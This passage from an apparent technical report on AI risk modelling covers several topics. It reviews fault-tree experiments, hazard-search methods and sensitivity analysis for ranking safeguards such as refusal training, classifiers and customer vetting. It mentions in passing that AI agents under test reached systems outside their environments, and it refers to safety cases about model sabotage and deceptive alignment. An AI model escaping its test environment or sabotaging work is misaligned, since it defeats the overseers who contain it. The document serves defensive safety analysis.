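Everett and Dezfuli's method requires someone to judge how complete an analysis is, and anyone reviewing a safety case makes the same judgement informally. In *Fault Trees*, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people do this. They removed branches from a fault tree for a car that won't start and checked whether readers allowed for the missing causes. On average, readers made far too little allowance for them.

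### The pruned trees

The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. Each listed specific causes, such as corroded terminals or lights left on. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many delays each branch caused. One group of students saw the whole tree, and two smaller groups each saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

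The test compares two groups of similar students, so it doesn't require anyone to know why cars really fail to start. Students who saw the full tree blamed the starting system, the ignition and mischief for 39% of delays, and "all other problems" for another 8%. Students who saw a tree without those three branches should therefore have blamed "all other problems" for about 47% of delays, but they put the figure at 14%.

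Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report this result in *Facts vs. Fears*, along with the results for the other student group and for professional mechanics. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of the missing branches' percentage that people moved to "all other problems".

| Who saw the pruned tree | Missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" expected | "Other" given | Share moved |
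|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The full-tree figures come from 93 students and 13 mechanics. Every group assigned most of the missing branches' percentage to the branches still shown.

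The missing causes were familiar ones. Students who saw the full tree attributed 26% of delays to the battery alone, but students whose tree had no battery branch attributed only 23% to all unlisted causes, including flat batteries.

These answers can be converted into Everett and Dezfuli's completeness factor. The first group of students treated their tree as 86% complete, but the full-tree answers imply it was 53% complete. For the second group, the figures were 77% and 39%. If the second group had been choosing one of NASA's multipliers for known risk, they would have picked about 1.3 when they needed 2.6.

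In a follow-up study, Slovic and colleagues got the same result. They also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. This makes the problem worse for a safety case. A missing pathway already lowers the computed risk, and these readers lowered their own estimates too, rather than raising them to allow for overlooked causes.

The visible branches kept their order in all three groups. For the first group of students, the battery, fuel and engine shares each grew by a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6, much as the forgotten test server changed every safeguard's FV in proportion. The mechanics' shares grew less evenly, to 2.4 times the full-tree value for the fuel system but only 1.2 times for the battery. Even when the visible branches stay in order, the ranking can omit an important one. The starting system came second when students saw the full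 tree, with 19.5% of delays, which is more than the first pruned group attributed to all unlisted causes together.

The same habit could preserve a wrong ranking of safeguards. At the invented AI company, the missing fine-tuning route carries 77% of the true risk. Suppose a reviewer would assign the route that 77% if the safety case listed it, but moves only part of it to "other" when the route is missing. The reviewer would then put unlisted risk at 12% of the total at the first student group's rate, or 31% at the mechanics' rate. Even if the reviewer guessed that all unlisted risk passed through customer vetting, it would have to be 25% of the total for vetting to match the classifier on FV, and 40% for vetting to match refusal training. Vetting would therefore stay last at the students' rate and rise only to second at the mechanics' rate, when it belongs first.

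### One branch presented as two

Fischhoff and colleagues also varied how the tree presented the causes it did include. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. Splitting one branch into two made people think its contents were more important.

This suggests that describing one safeguard at length in a safety case may do less harm than listing its many parts. For example, a developer's diagram might show refusal training as a single box but split the classifiers into three boxes, for requests, answers and whole conversations. If reviewers respond as the participants did, they will overrate the classifiers, whether or not the developer intended it. DeepMind's safety case ran a similar risk with its evidence, since it cited eleven tests of situational awareness that the outside reviewers counted as about three.

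Splitting a safeguard has the opposite effect on calculated FV. The invented company's classifier misses 2% of dangerous answers and has an FV of 0.67. Suppose half of the misses happen because the answer is in an unfamiliar language and half because it is in code. If an analyst enters these as two basic events, each gets an FV of 0.33, level with customer vetting. RAW stays at 33.7 for both, because either cause is enough to defeat the classifier. NEI avoids the problem by adding up a component's FV over all the ways it can fail. Readers judging a diagram by eye have no such rule, so it would help if developers drew all their safeguards at the same level of detail.

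### Why readers give too little to "other"

Psychologists have proposed three explanations for the result, which have different implications for a reviewer. The first is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People can easily think of an empty tank when they read "fuel system", but "all other problems" doesn't suggest any particular fault. The second is ambiguity. Some faults fit more than one category, so a person who can't find the starting system on the tree may count a faulty starter under the battery. The third is credibility. Readers may assume that whoever drew the tree knew the subject and included everything important, in which case a small number for "other" is a reasonable inference.

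Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied the credibility of the cover story and, separately, observed how people came up with causes and how they sorted causes into categories. Biased availability was a broad threat to such estimates. Ambiguity added to the error wherever a tree's designer could not remove it. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like, but Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the underestimate to credibility.

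If that holds for safety cases, telling reviewers to be suspicious of the developer won't help much by itself, because they still have to think of the missing route. It also gives some support to the advice from DeepMind's outside reviewers to analyse pathways before reading the developer's list. Credibility could still matter more in practice than in the laboratory, because a cover story about cars is a weak substitute for a report from a company whose engineers know far more about the system than the reviewer does.

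Availability affects what people recall as well as how much. In studies described by Slovic and colleagues, students and members of the League of Women Voters judged how often 41 causes of death occur. They rated homicide about as common as death by stroke, though stroke killed about eleven times as many people. Their estimates correlated at about 0.7 with the number of deaths that two newspapers reported from each cause, although Slovic and colleagues point out that newspapers may also follow their readers' concerns. A reviewer of an AI system who tries to list from memory what belongs under "other" will probably think of jailbreaks that made the news. Few outsiders would have considered that Anthropic's classifiers might be off on its contractor platforms before Anthropic disclosed that they had been.

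An ambiguous event name can hide a pathway even from a reviewer who knows about it. A reviewer might know that customers can fine-tune a model to remove its refusal training, see the event "refusal training fails" in the invented company's fault tree, and conclude that the tree already covers the attack. But that event's probability of 0.1 is for a model nobody has tampered with. After fine-tuning, the probability is 1 and vetting is the only safeguard left. The reviewer would have accepted a tree that ranks vetting last, despite recognising the danger.

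### How much expertise helps

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing percentage to "other", while the students who saw the same pruned tree moved 16%. With so few mechanics, some of the difference may be chance. But a later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, reports a similar pattern in its first experiment. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, though they too failed to adjust completely.

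A trained reviewer would probably do better than a student, provided the training covers the part of the system where the pathway is missing. A mechanic's experience covers the whole car, but AI reviewers are more likely to be expert in one area, such as jailbreaks, and to know little about how a company sets up its contractors' accounts or who can change a live service. An outside reviewer usually knows less about these things than the developer's staff, who wrote the incomplete list.

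Experts can also be overconfident. Slovic and colleagues cite a study that asked seven internationally known engineers how high an embankment would have to be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. In another experiment, ordinary participants who put the odds of being right at 100 to 1 were right only 73% of the time. A 20-minute lecture on probability and odds helped somewhat, but people who gave odds of 50 to 1 or better were still right only 83% of the time.

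This matters most when a safety case relies on expert opinion about whether it is complete, as the misuse case by Clymer and colleagues does. In effect, its experts give "all other pathways" a very low estimate. The experiments suggest that people tend to set that estimate too low even when they know the missing causes well.

The estimate may also depend on the wording of the question. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which four groups estimated how deadly various illnesses are, each answering a differently worded question. For asthma, their answers converted to 12, 14, 155 and 599 deaths per 100,000 people with the illness. The correct figure was 33. A developer that wants an estimate for a residual pathway could ask its experts what share of successful attacks would come through unlisted routes, then ask how many successful attacks they expect through unlisted routes for every one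 through a listed route. If the two answers disagree badly, neither is a sound basis for a ranking.

### From cars to AI systems

The car experiments were in some ways an easy test, because almost every driver has heard of a flat battery and participants only had to remember it. An AI reviewer may be looking for a route that nobody has used, towards a harm that has never happened. Slovic and colleagues cite research on people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat the largest recent flood as the upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. For the worst harms in an AI safety case, reviewers may not have even a past event to use as a limit.

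In other ways the test was harder than a real review. The instructions asked participants to fill in a few percentages but didn't ask them to search for missing causes. DeepMind's outside reviewers set out to find routes to harm and described four. But nobody knows how many routes existed, so the reviewers' detection rate is unknown and can't be compared with the mechanics' 41%.

The car tree also has no safeguards in it. Each branch is enough to stop the car, so participants only had to judge how much was missing. To correct a ranking, a reviewer also has to judge which safeguards the missing pathway passes through, and the car experiments didn't measure this.

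Researchers could test whether reviewers notice a missing pathway and whether its absence changes how they rank safeguards. They could take a detailed safety case, remove a pathway that only one safeguard blocks, and randomly assign reviewers to the full or shortened version. Each reviewer would estimate the risk from unlisted pathways, name any that are missing, and rank the safeguards. Some reviewers could list pathways before opening the document, and others could work with an AI system, which might suggest the missing pathway or might only elaborate on the listed ones. No published study appears to have done this with an AI safety case, so it would be unwise to assume that a reviewer who reports no missing pathways would have noticed one.

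## Checks that look for missing pathways

Besides judging whether a developer's list of pathways looks complete, reviewers can search the system by a fixed procedure, ask two teams to list pathways separately, bring in outsiders, or compare the list with past incidents. Bounding analysis can't replace these checks because it works only for known omissions.

| Check | What it can turn up | Cost | Evidence |
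|---|---|---|---|
| Working through a taxonomy of the AI system's features | Harm from abilities and permissions nobody had considered | Not measured | No known trial |
| Analysing who controls what (STPA) | Harm from commands and settings when nothing has broken | About a third more time than fault trees | One student experiment and a few case studies |
| Two teams listing routes separately | Routes one team overlooks, and a rough count of those both overlook | A second team | Two hospital studies |
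| Outside review | Assumptions that everyone inside the company shares | Four person-months for DeepMind's scheming case | Reviews that found gaps, but no known detection rate |
| Comparing the list with past incidents | Routes that people have already noticed | Little, if a good log exists | One hospital study |

Most of this evidence comes from hospitals, aircraft and classrooms, so it is a better guide to how people search for hazards in general than to how they would search for them in an AI system.

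### Searching by feature and by control

PRA for AI is a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI systems. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe it, analysts start from the features of the system, which the framework calls aspects, instead of from well-known attacks. The taxonomy has four top-level categories:

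- capabilities, or what the system can do;
- domain knowledge, or what it knows about subjects such as chemistry;
- affordances, or what its setting allows, such as running code;
- impact domains, or the parts of society it could harm.

For each aspect, analysts ask whether it could be a bottleneck, how it combines with other aspects, and how it could cause harm both by working well and by working badly. They then trace routes forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that analysts consider how harm might grow along each route, for instance when small errors accumulate or failures occur together. Finally, analysts place each route in broad bands of severity and likelihood.

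If DeepMind had asked how each ability could cause harm by working badly, it might have found the pathway its reviewers found, in which an assistant's honest coding mistake brings down a live service. Going through the affordances might lead the invented company to ask whether customers can fine-tune its model. But the aspects describe the AI system more than the company around it, so an analyst could still miss a setting that turns off the classifiers for contractors.

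Jackson and colleagues call the framework "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of them. No published experiment appears to have tested whether analysts find more routes with the taxonomy than without it.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers more of the surrounding organisation. Leveson (2013), in *STPA Primer*, gives her method the same goal as any other hazard analysis, to identify the scenarios that lead to losses, but bases it on a different theory of accidents. Fault trees usually treat accidents as the result of something failing, whereas in STPA they happen because the people and software controlling a process don't keep it within safe limits, which is possible even when every part works as designed. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, names flawed requirements as one important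 cause that fault trees overlook.

Analysts begin an STPA by listing the losses they want to prevent and drawing a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then look for control actions that could be unsafe, such as a command given at the wrong time or left in force too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could happen. In Touzet and colleagues' example, an automated policy checker and a human team both control what a language model may answer. The checker approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory protocol, and the human override comes too late.

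The setting that turned off Anthropic's classifiers on its contractor platforms belongs on such a diagram as a control action. An STPA analyst would ask where using the setting would be unsafe and how anyone would find out that it was on. An analyst working from the fault-tree event "classifier fails" would have less reason to ask, because the classifiers were turned off and had not failed. This is hindsight, though, and an analyst who didn't know about the contractor platforms would not have put them on the diagram.

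STPA doesn't assign probabilities. An analyst who finds a route with STPA still has to add it to the fault tree and estimate its likelihood before the ranking of safeguards can change.

### STPA and fault trees on the same system

Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*. ARP 4761 is an aviation guideline whose process includes fault trees and common-cause analysis. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), STPA identified hazards that the ARP 4761 process missed, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. The comparison somewhat favours STPA, because its inventor's team carried out the STPA analysis and compared it with a worked example from the guideline, which may be less thorough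 than a manufacturer's full analysis.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a more even test at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups and trained each group for two hours before each task. Each group worked on train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, using a different method for each. The methods were fault trees, STPA, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts go through the parts of a system or the steps of a process and ask how each could fail. The students wrote down the requirements the software had to meet to be safe.

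| Method | Share of all requirements | Share of types of requirement | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 |

The shares in the first column add up to exactly 100%. If the total counted each requirement once, that would mean no two methods ever produced the same requirement. More likely, the total counts duplicates, in which case the column only shows the relative lengths of the lists. It doesn't show that the fault-tree groups missed 77% of what there was to find.

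The STPA groups also worked longer. Based on the averages, they wrote about 45% more requirements an hour than the fault-tree groups, but only about 10% more than the FMEA groups. Part of the scheme for sorting requirements into types came from Leveson's own book, which may have helped STPA in the second column. The experiment used inexperienced students and had only three lists for each method. It is fair evidence that STPA prompts people to write down more kinds of problem, but not that STPA would find a particular missing pathway.

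Ordinary STPA may leave gaps in AI systems too. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, an extended version that also covers how developers build a model and how its machine-learning functions work in detail. In the paper's own comparison, ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards, while DeepSTPA took longer and was more complex. The invented company's refusal training and classifier share a weakness that arose during development, so an analyst who studied only the running service could miss this common cause.

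### How far separate lists overlap

If people could reliably find every hazard, two competent teams would produce nearly the same list. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) tested this at a London service for patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. They formed two teams of five, matched by profession, and gave both the same facilitators and diagram of the work. One team spent two hours on a structured "what if" exercise and listed 61 risks. The other spent six hours, including lunch, on a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and listed 72.

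Fewer than half of each team's risks appeared on the other team's list. The facilitators could have carried ideas from one session to the other, which should have made the lists more alike. The two lists also had little in common with the risks the service had already found through incident investigations, staff interviews and board meetings.

The teams also disagreed about priorities. The what-if team chose the incorrect recording of a blood-test result as one of its three most important risks. The FMEA team listed five risks at the same step but did not give the highest rating to any that it took further. The what-if exercise produced 85% as many risks in a third of the time. However, the what-if team listed 16 risks at the first step and only five at the last, while the FMEA team listed eight at the first and 12 at the last. In a short session, a team may use up much of its attention on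 the early steps.

Potts and colleagues changed both the team and the method, so they can't tell whether the team or the method made the lists differ. In a British hospital trust, two teams used the same method, FMEA, to analyze the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They divided the process into similar steps and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

FMEA teams usually rank the failures they find by multiplying scores for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) calls this mathematically flawed, because the scores only put failures in order. A failure scored 3, 8 and 8 has the same product, 192, as one scored 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity score by one point adds 64 to the first product but only 24 to the second. A developer that uses FMEA to search for pathways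 should therefore not rank its safeguards by these products.

### Estimating how many routes are missing

The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of how many routes neither team found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way: they mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many in a second catch have marks. Suppose team A lists 20 pathways and team B lists 15, with 10 in common. Team A found 10 of B's 15, so it seems to find about two-thirds of what exists. If its 20 pathways are two-thirds of the total, the total is 30:

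$$N \approx \frac{n_A\,n_B}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of pathways on both. Together the teams have found $20 + 15 - 10 = 25$ pathways, which leaves about five that neither team has found. The same formula gives about 147 possible failures for the two antibiotics, of which the hospital teams had found 83.

The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. Eight shared pathways would give a total of 37.5, and 12 would give 25. Somebody also has to decide whether two differently worded entries describe the same pathway. Two of the researchers on the warfarin study agreed only moderately when they first compared the lists, and had to add a category for partial matches.

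The formula assumes that a route on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. In practice, some routes are easier to think of, and both teams tend to find those. The next table uses average numbers to show how the same two lists could come from a system with 60 routes.

| Routes | Number | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to think of | 20 | 16 | 12 | 9.6 |
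| Hard to think of | 40 | 4 | 3 | 0.3 |
| All | 60 | 20 | 15 | 9.9 |

The lists have the same lengths and almost the same overlap as before, so the formula again gives about 30, half the true number. A route that neither team could have thought of doesn't affect the estimate. Two teams from one AI company are likely to share blind spots because they have read the same design documents and heard about the same attacks.

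The hospital teams seem to have had such a blind spot. Neither listed omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often. If the lists had been independent, each team would have had about a 34% chance of listing any given failure, and 44% of failures would have been missing from both lists. Some shared gaps are therefore unremarkable, but it is more surprising that both teams missed the most commonly reported failure.

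The formula can also overestimate the total, as it will if one team studies software while the other studies staff, because their lists will overlap little. Teams with different methods find more pathways between them, but their overlap is a less reliable guide to how many remain unfound.

Even a correct count doesn't directly measure risk. The invented company's original model omitted the fine-tuning pathway, so it contained two of the three pathways (67%) but only 23% of the risk. Five missing pathways out of 30 might likewise carry almost none of the risk or most of it.

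The count becomes more useful for ranking if the teams sort their pathways by safeguard. Suppose customer vetting guards six of the pathways on team A's list in the first example and five of those on team B's, with two on both lists.

| Pathways | Team A | Team B | In common | Found in all | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded by vetting | 6 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 15 |
| Not guarded by vetting | 14 | 10 | 8 | 16 | 17.5 |

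The teams appear to have found about 90% of the pathways that avoid vetting but only 60% of those it guards. A low rank for vetting is therefore less reliable, and the company should look for more pathways that vetting guards. The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, because one more match among the vetting pathways would lower their estimated total from 15 to 10. The two estimates also add up to 32.5, more than the 30 from the combined lists, because the combined calculation does not account for some pathways being harder to find.

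### Incident records and outsiders

A comparison with past incidents can reveal a blind spot that two teams share. Shebl and colleagues found 22 relevant incidents in three years of the hospital trust's reports, 13 of which were of types that the FMEA teams had listed. The other nine were seven omitted doses and two prescriptions for the wrong route. The comparison needed only an existing database, but it could reveal only failures that had already happened and been reported. The incidents that matched the teams' lists had caused minor harm at most, so such a record may be little help in identifying rare disasters.

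Shebl and colleagues also showed the lists to 56 health professionals who had not taken part. Three replied, all of them consultants. One pointed out failures that both teams had missed, such as not checking for allergies or not recording the patient's weight and age. A single fresh reader can therefore be useful, but a developer can't count on busy outsiders to volunteer.

METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and March 2026. If a reviewer starts from the developer's finished report and agrees that it covers every pathway, that is weaker evidence of completeness than if the two had listed the pathways separately and their lists matched. A developer could ask its reviewer to list pathways before seeing the report, then publish how much the two lists overlap.

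Outsiders should also ask which activities the safety case covers. In 2026, AI agents under test reached computer systems outside their test environments. Neither of the published cases discussed earlier lists this pathway. The misuse case by Clymer and colleagues covers a public interface, and the three threats in DeepMind's case are all forms of sabotage. Anyone who drew the testing system as part of an STPA would at least have to ask what keeps the agents inside it.

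Lack of time limits all these checks. At the hospital described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 topics for FMEA in six months, completed eight, and dropped seven because the participants had no time. Potts and colleagues recommend combining the results of several methods, but *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 49 of 62 studies used only one method. An AI developer releasing a new model every few months would be under similar time pressure, and might do better to repeat two quick, separate searches than to plan one long analysis and never finish it.

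### Whether a safety case should map the risks

Touzet and colleagues doubt that a safety case is the right place to look for a complete list of routes to harm. They say that someone writing a safety case looks for the minimum evidence needed for a credible argument that the system is safe, whereas a risk modeller tries to follow every route from a hazard to the harm. A developer can support a safety claim with a test result or compliance with a standard, and neither corresponds to a particular sequence of events. The developer can also replace a claim it can't test with a related one it can, as DeepMind did when it tested two abilities to support a claim about severe harm. Touzet and colleagues also cite a 2011 critique by Leveson, who warned that a convincing argument can hide failure scenarios nobody has examined.

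Defeaters, the reasons an argument might fail, can each point to a pathway to harm. Touzet and colleagues accept that this helps, but say it still leaves an incomplete picture. Each defeater belongs to a step in the argument, so a pathway that no step mentions may never get one. DeepMind's reviewers recorded defeaters and also searched separately for pathways to harm.

Another answer is that a proper safety case already rests on a risk model. Feakins and colleagues write that safety engineers always begin by defining the system and identifying its hazards, and that the safety case presents the results of this work. Engineers record each hazard and what they have done about it in a hazard log, which they update throughout the system's life. Feakins and colleagues call a case that merely confirms a decision "paper safety". On this view, Touzet and colleagues have described a badly made safety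 case. But even a well-made case can cover too few hazards. The example argument in Feakins and colleagues covers two hazardous events, deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' goals) and a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The two sides agree on much of what a developer should do, since Touzet and colleagues also want risk models to serve as evidence in safety cases. But they have the stronger argument about ranking safeguards. A developer needs the routes themselves to calculate an importance measure, because a list of defeaters doesn't show which safeguards must fail together or how often.

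However, a risk model can also be incomplete. Touzet and colleagues recommend fault trees among other methods for mapping routes, but the groups that used fault trees in Stuttgart wrote the shortest lists. Jackson and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Touzet's paper, report from a workshop of 22 experts that many current AI risk models may give only a lower bound on the risk because they cover selected scenarios. There is no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is large enough.

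Jackson and colleagues think a lower bound on risk may be good enough for deciding which safeguards to improve first. The invented company is a counter-example, because its modelled risk was a valid lower bound but its ranking was wrong. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that it is a good sign if several models built on different assumptions rank the possible improvements in the same order, even when their estimates of total risk differ. That depends on whether the models omit the same pathway. Two teams that both overlooked fine-tuning would agree that vetting mattered least.

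## Sensitivity analysis that allows for missing pathways

A company can't be sure it has found every pathway, however carefully it searches, but it can test how much its ranking of safeguards depends on having found them all. Ordinary sensitivity analysis doesn't test this, because the analyst changes the numbers in the risk model but not the pathways.

### Stable rankings that are wrong

At the invented company with three safeguards, refusal training ranks first on FV because both modelled routes pass through it. Its FV stays at 1 however much an analyst changes the three failure probabilities and the two attempt rates, so no other safeguard can overtake it. This ranking was the most stable result in the original model, but it was wrong, because customer vetting overtakes refusal training once the model includes customers who fine-tune the refusal training away.

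A more careful kind of sensitivity analysis is falsely reassuring in the same way. *Prioritizing Failure Events in Fault Tree Analysis Using Interval-valued Probability Estimates* (Toppila and Salo, 2012) replaces each probability with a range. For example, if a component fails 20 times in 1,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its failure probability runs from 0.012 to 0.031. One component "dominates" another if its importance is at least as great for every combination of values within the ranges, and greater for some. If neither dominates, the analyst leaves the pair unranked.

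Their small example has seven components. The system fails if component 1 or 2 fails, and 3 or 4 fails, and either 7 fails or 5 and 6 both fail. To compare the FV of components 1 and 5, the analyst subtracts one numerator from the other and cancels what they share. Component 1 is more important when

$$p_1 p_7 > p_2\,p_5\,p_6$$

If every probability lies between 0.01 and 0.03, the left side is at least 0.0001 and the right side is at most 0.000027, so component 1 dominates. Toppila and Salo report that no component dominates another when the upper limit rises to 0.04. But their cut sets imply that this pair would keep its order, because the right side would be at most 0.000064, still below 0.0001.

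They also tried the method on a nuclear plant's residual heat removal system, with 31 basic events and 147 minimal cut sets. Few events dominated others. The fifth-ranked event had an FV eleven times that of the twelfth, yet neither dominated the other. An engineer who relied on the single values would have been far too confident in ranking the fifth above the twelfth.

Suppose the invented company allows each of its failure probabilities to be half or double the estimate. Refusal training still dominates both other safeguards on FV, while the classifier and vetting can change places. The company could report refusal training as first and each of the other two as second or third. Including the fine-tuning route moves vetting to first, outside its reported range, which accounts only for errors in the probability estimates.

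RAW needs more care when the inputs are uncertain, because it is a ratio. *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, an earlier paper by Borgonovo and Smith, points out that analysts usually calculate both halves of the ratio from single input values, although expected risk can differ from the risk at the expected inputs. For example, suppose two identical pumps back each other up, and engineers think both have the same failure probability, which is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.03. At the average of 0.02, the chance that both fail is 0.0004, which gives each pump a RAW of 50. But the expected chance that both fail is $(0.01^2 + 0.03^2)/2 = 0.0005$, which gives a RAW of 40.

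Borgonovo and Smith extend RAW to give a ranking that is robust to this kind of uncertainty, and apply it to a risk model for NASA lunar missions. Their extension could matter for an AI company that estimates how well refusal training and its classifier work from the same red-team exercise, since an error in the exercise would affect both estimates. But if the uncertainties are independent and the averages stay the same, widening the distributions doesn't change expected risk in the three-safeguard model.

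Newer methods measure how much each uncertain input affects the whole distribution of results. *Uncertainty Importance Evaluation in Probabilistic Risk Assessment Using Wasserstein Distance* (Narukawa, Guichard and Takata, 2026) fixes one input at a time, calculates how far the distribution moves, and separates the change in its average from the change in its shape. In numerical tests, the results broadly agreed with an older measure by Borgonovo but responded more strongly to large shifts. A company can use such methods to decide which estimate to improve first, but they can't assign any importance to a missing pathway because it has no estimate to fix or vary.

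### Adding a route of unknown size

To test the structure, the analyst has to add to it, most simply with a residual pathway, as in Everett and Dezfuli's method. The analyst chooses which safeguards the pathway passes through, raises its risk from zero and notes the level at which the ranking changes, then repeats this for other combinations of safeguards.

Three safeguards give eight combinations, including a route that bypasses them all. For the invented company, whose modelled risk is 0.003 successful attacks a year, the results are:

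| Safeguards on the missing route | Omitted risk a year that first produces a tie on FV | On RAW |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | never |
| Refusal training | never | 0.0079 |
| Classifier | 0.0010 | never |
| Vetting | 0.0010 | 0.0004 |
| Refusal training and classifier | never | never |
| Refusal training and vetting | 0.0010 | 0.0008 |
| Classifier and vetting | 0.0010 | 0.0004 |
| All three | never | 0.0008 |

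Any omission above these values changes the order. For half of the combinations, no omission, however large, changes the order on FV. A reviewer can use the other combinations to decide where to look for missing routes, especially after converting the risk into a number of attempts. On a route through vetting alone, one attempt every fifty years is enough to produce a tie on FV, as before. On a route through all three safeguards, a tie on RAW takes eight attempts a year, which the company would probably notice.

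The number of combinations doubles with each added safeguard, so ten safeguards have 1,024. An analyst who wants only the smallest omission that could change the ranking needs to test just ten routes, each through a single safeguard. Adding a second safeguard to a route raises the second one's importance too, which can't help the first overtake it.

The company can list these tipping points beside the ranks. The classifier's FV entry might read: "second; vetting ties with it if missing routes through vetting, but not the classifier, add 0.001 attacks a year." Readers can then debate whether such routes are likely, rather than whether the model is complete.

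A tipping point also changes as the company improves its safeguards. If the company halves refusal training's failure probability, the modelled risk through both the classifier and vetting also halves. Vetting then ranks equal to the classifier with only 0.0005 of omitted risk, so the ranking is more fragile even though the modelled risk is lower.

The sweep has limits too. Like the formulas behind it, it isn't suited to a weakness that two safeguards share. It also ranks only safeguards already on the list, so it could not have ranked the forgotten server's password first. And the analyst still needs some idea of how large the omission might be, perhaps from a Bayesian estimate like the one NASA's analysts proposed.

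Modelling a risk in more detail can create omissions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that an expert asked whether an attacker will get into a network can draw on implicit knowledge of many ways in, whereas a detailed breakdown will miss some. A company could look for these omissions by asking separate groups for the overall estimate and the detailed ones. If the overall estimate is much higher than the detailed ones imply, the difference suggests the size of a residual pathway and the step where it belongs. The groups might simply disagree, so the difference would be a reason to search for missing pathways at that step rather than a measurement of their size.

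### Failing several safeguards together

The sweep covers missing routes but not missing common causes. The analyst can test for a missing common cause by assuming that a whole group of safeguards fails, without specifying why, and calculating the risk. This also addresses the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' objection that a group can matter even when none of its members matters individually.

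| Safeguards that fail together | Successful attacks a year | RAW of the group | Chance of a shared failure that would double total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and classifier | 1.01 | 337 | 0.003 |
| Refusal training and vetting | 0.22 | 73 | 0.014 |
| Classifier and vetting | 0.12 | 40 | 0.026 |
| All three | 1.20 | 400 | 0.0025 |

The last column shows where to look for shared weaknesses. A style of request that defeats both refusal training and the classifier would double the risk if it appeared in only 0.3% of attempts, which cannot be inferred from the individual RAWs of 10 and 33.7. The classifier and vetting guard separate routes, so the increases in risk from losing each add up, and the group figure adds no information beyond the individual ones.

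This test still covers only the modelled routes. It puts the risk from losing both refusal training and vetting at 0.22, but adding the fine-tuning route would raise it to 0.42. The choice of groups also matters, because an analyst who groups safeguards by type might never test what happens when the classifiers and their logs fail together, which one setting caused on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

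### Choosing a set of safeguards

Instead of ranking components, some nuclear operators have used Top Event Prevention Analysis to choose which valves to test. The method starts from success paths, which are sets of components that prevent the accident as long as every component in the set works. The analyst looks for the smallest selections of components that include at least one from each minimal cut set. A stricter version requires two or more from each.

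The invented company has two cut sets. Refusal training and the classifier fail in one, and refusal training and vetting fail in the other. The company can therefore block both routes with refusal training alone, or with the classifier and vetting together. If it requires two safeguards on every route, it must select all three.

The stricter rule could have protected vetting from the effects of its low rank, because the company would have kept vetting to a high standard even without knowing about fine-tuning. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards similarly thought that the method might be good for defence in depth, the practice of keeping several layers of protection. But under the basic rule, a company looking for the shortest list would choose refusal training alone, which fine-tuning defeats completely. The other selection, the classifier and vetting, happens to block all three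 routes, but the company could not have found that reason to prefer it in the original model.

The method also assumes that a selected safeguard always works. The company would suffer 0.12 successful attacks a year if it kept only refusal training, which fails one time in ten, and 0.03 if it kept only the classifier and vetting. An analyst therefore has to check the selection against the probabilities afterwards. No selection blocks a route that none of the safeguards covers, such as the forgotten server.

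### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

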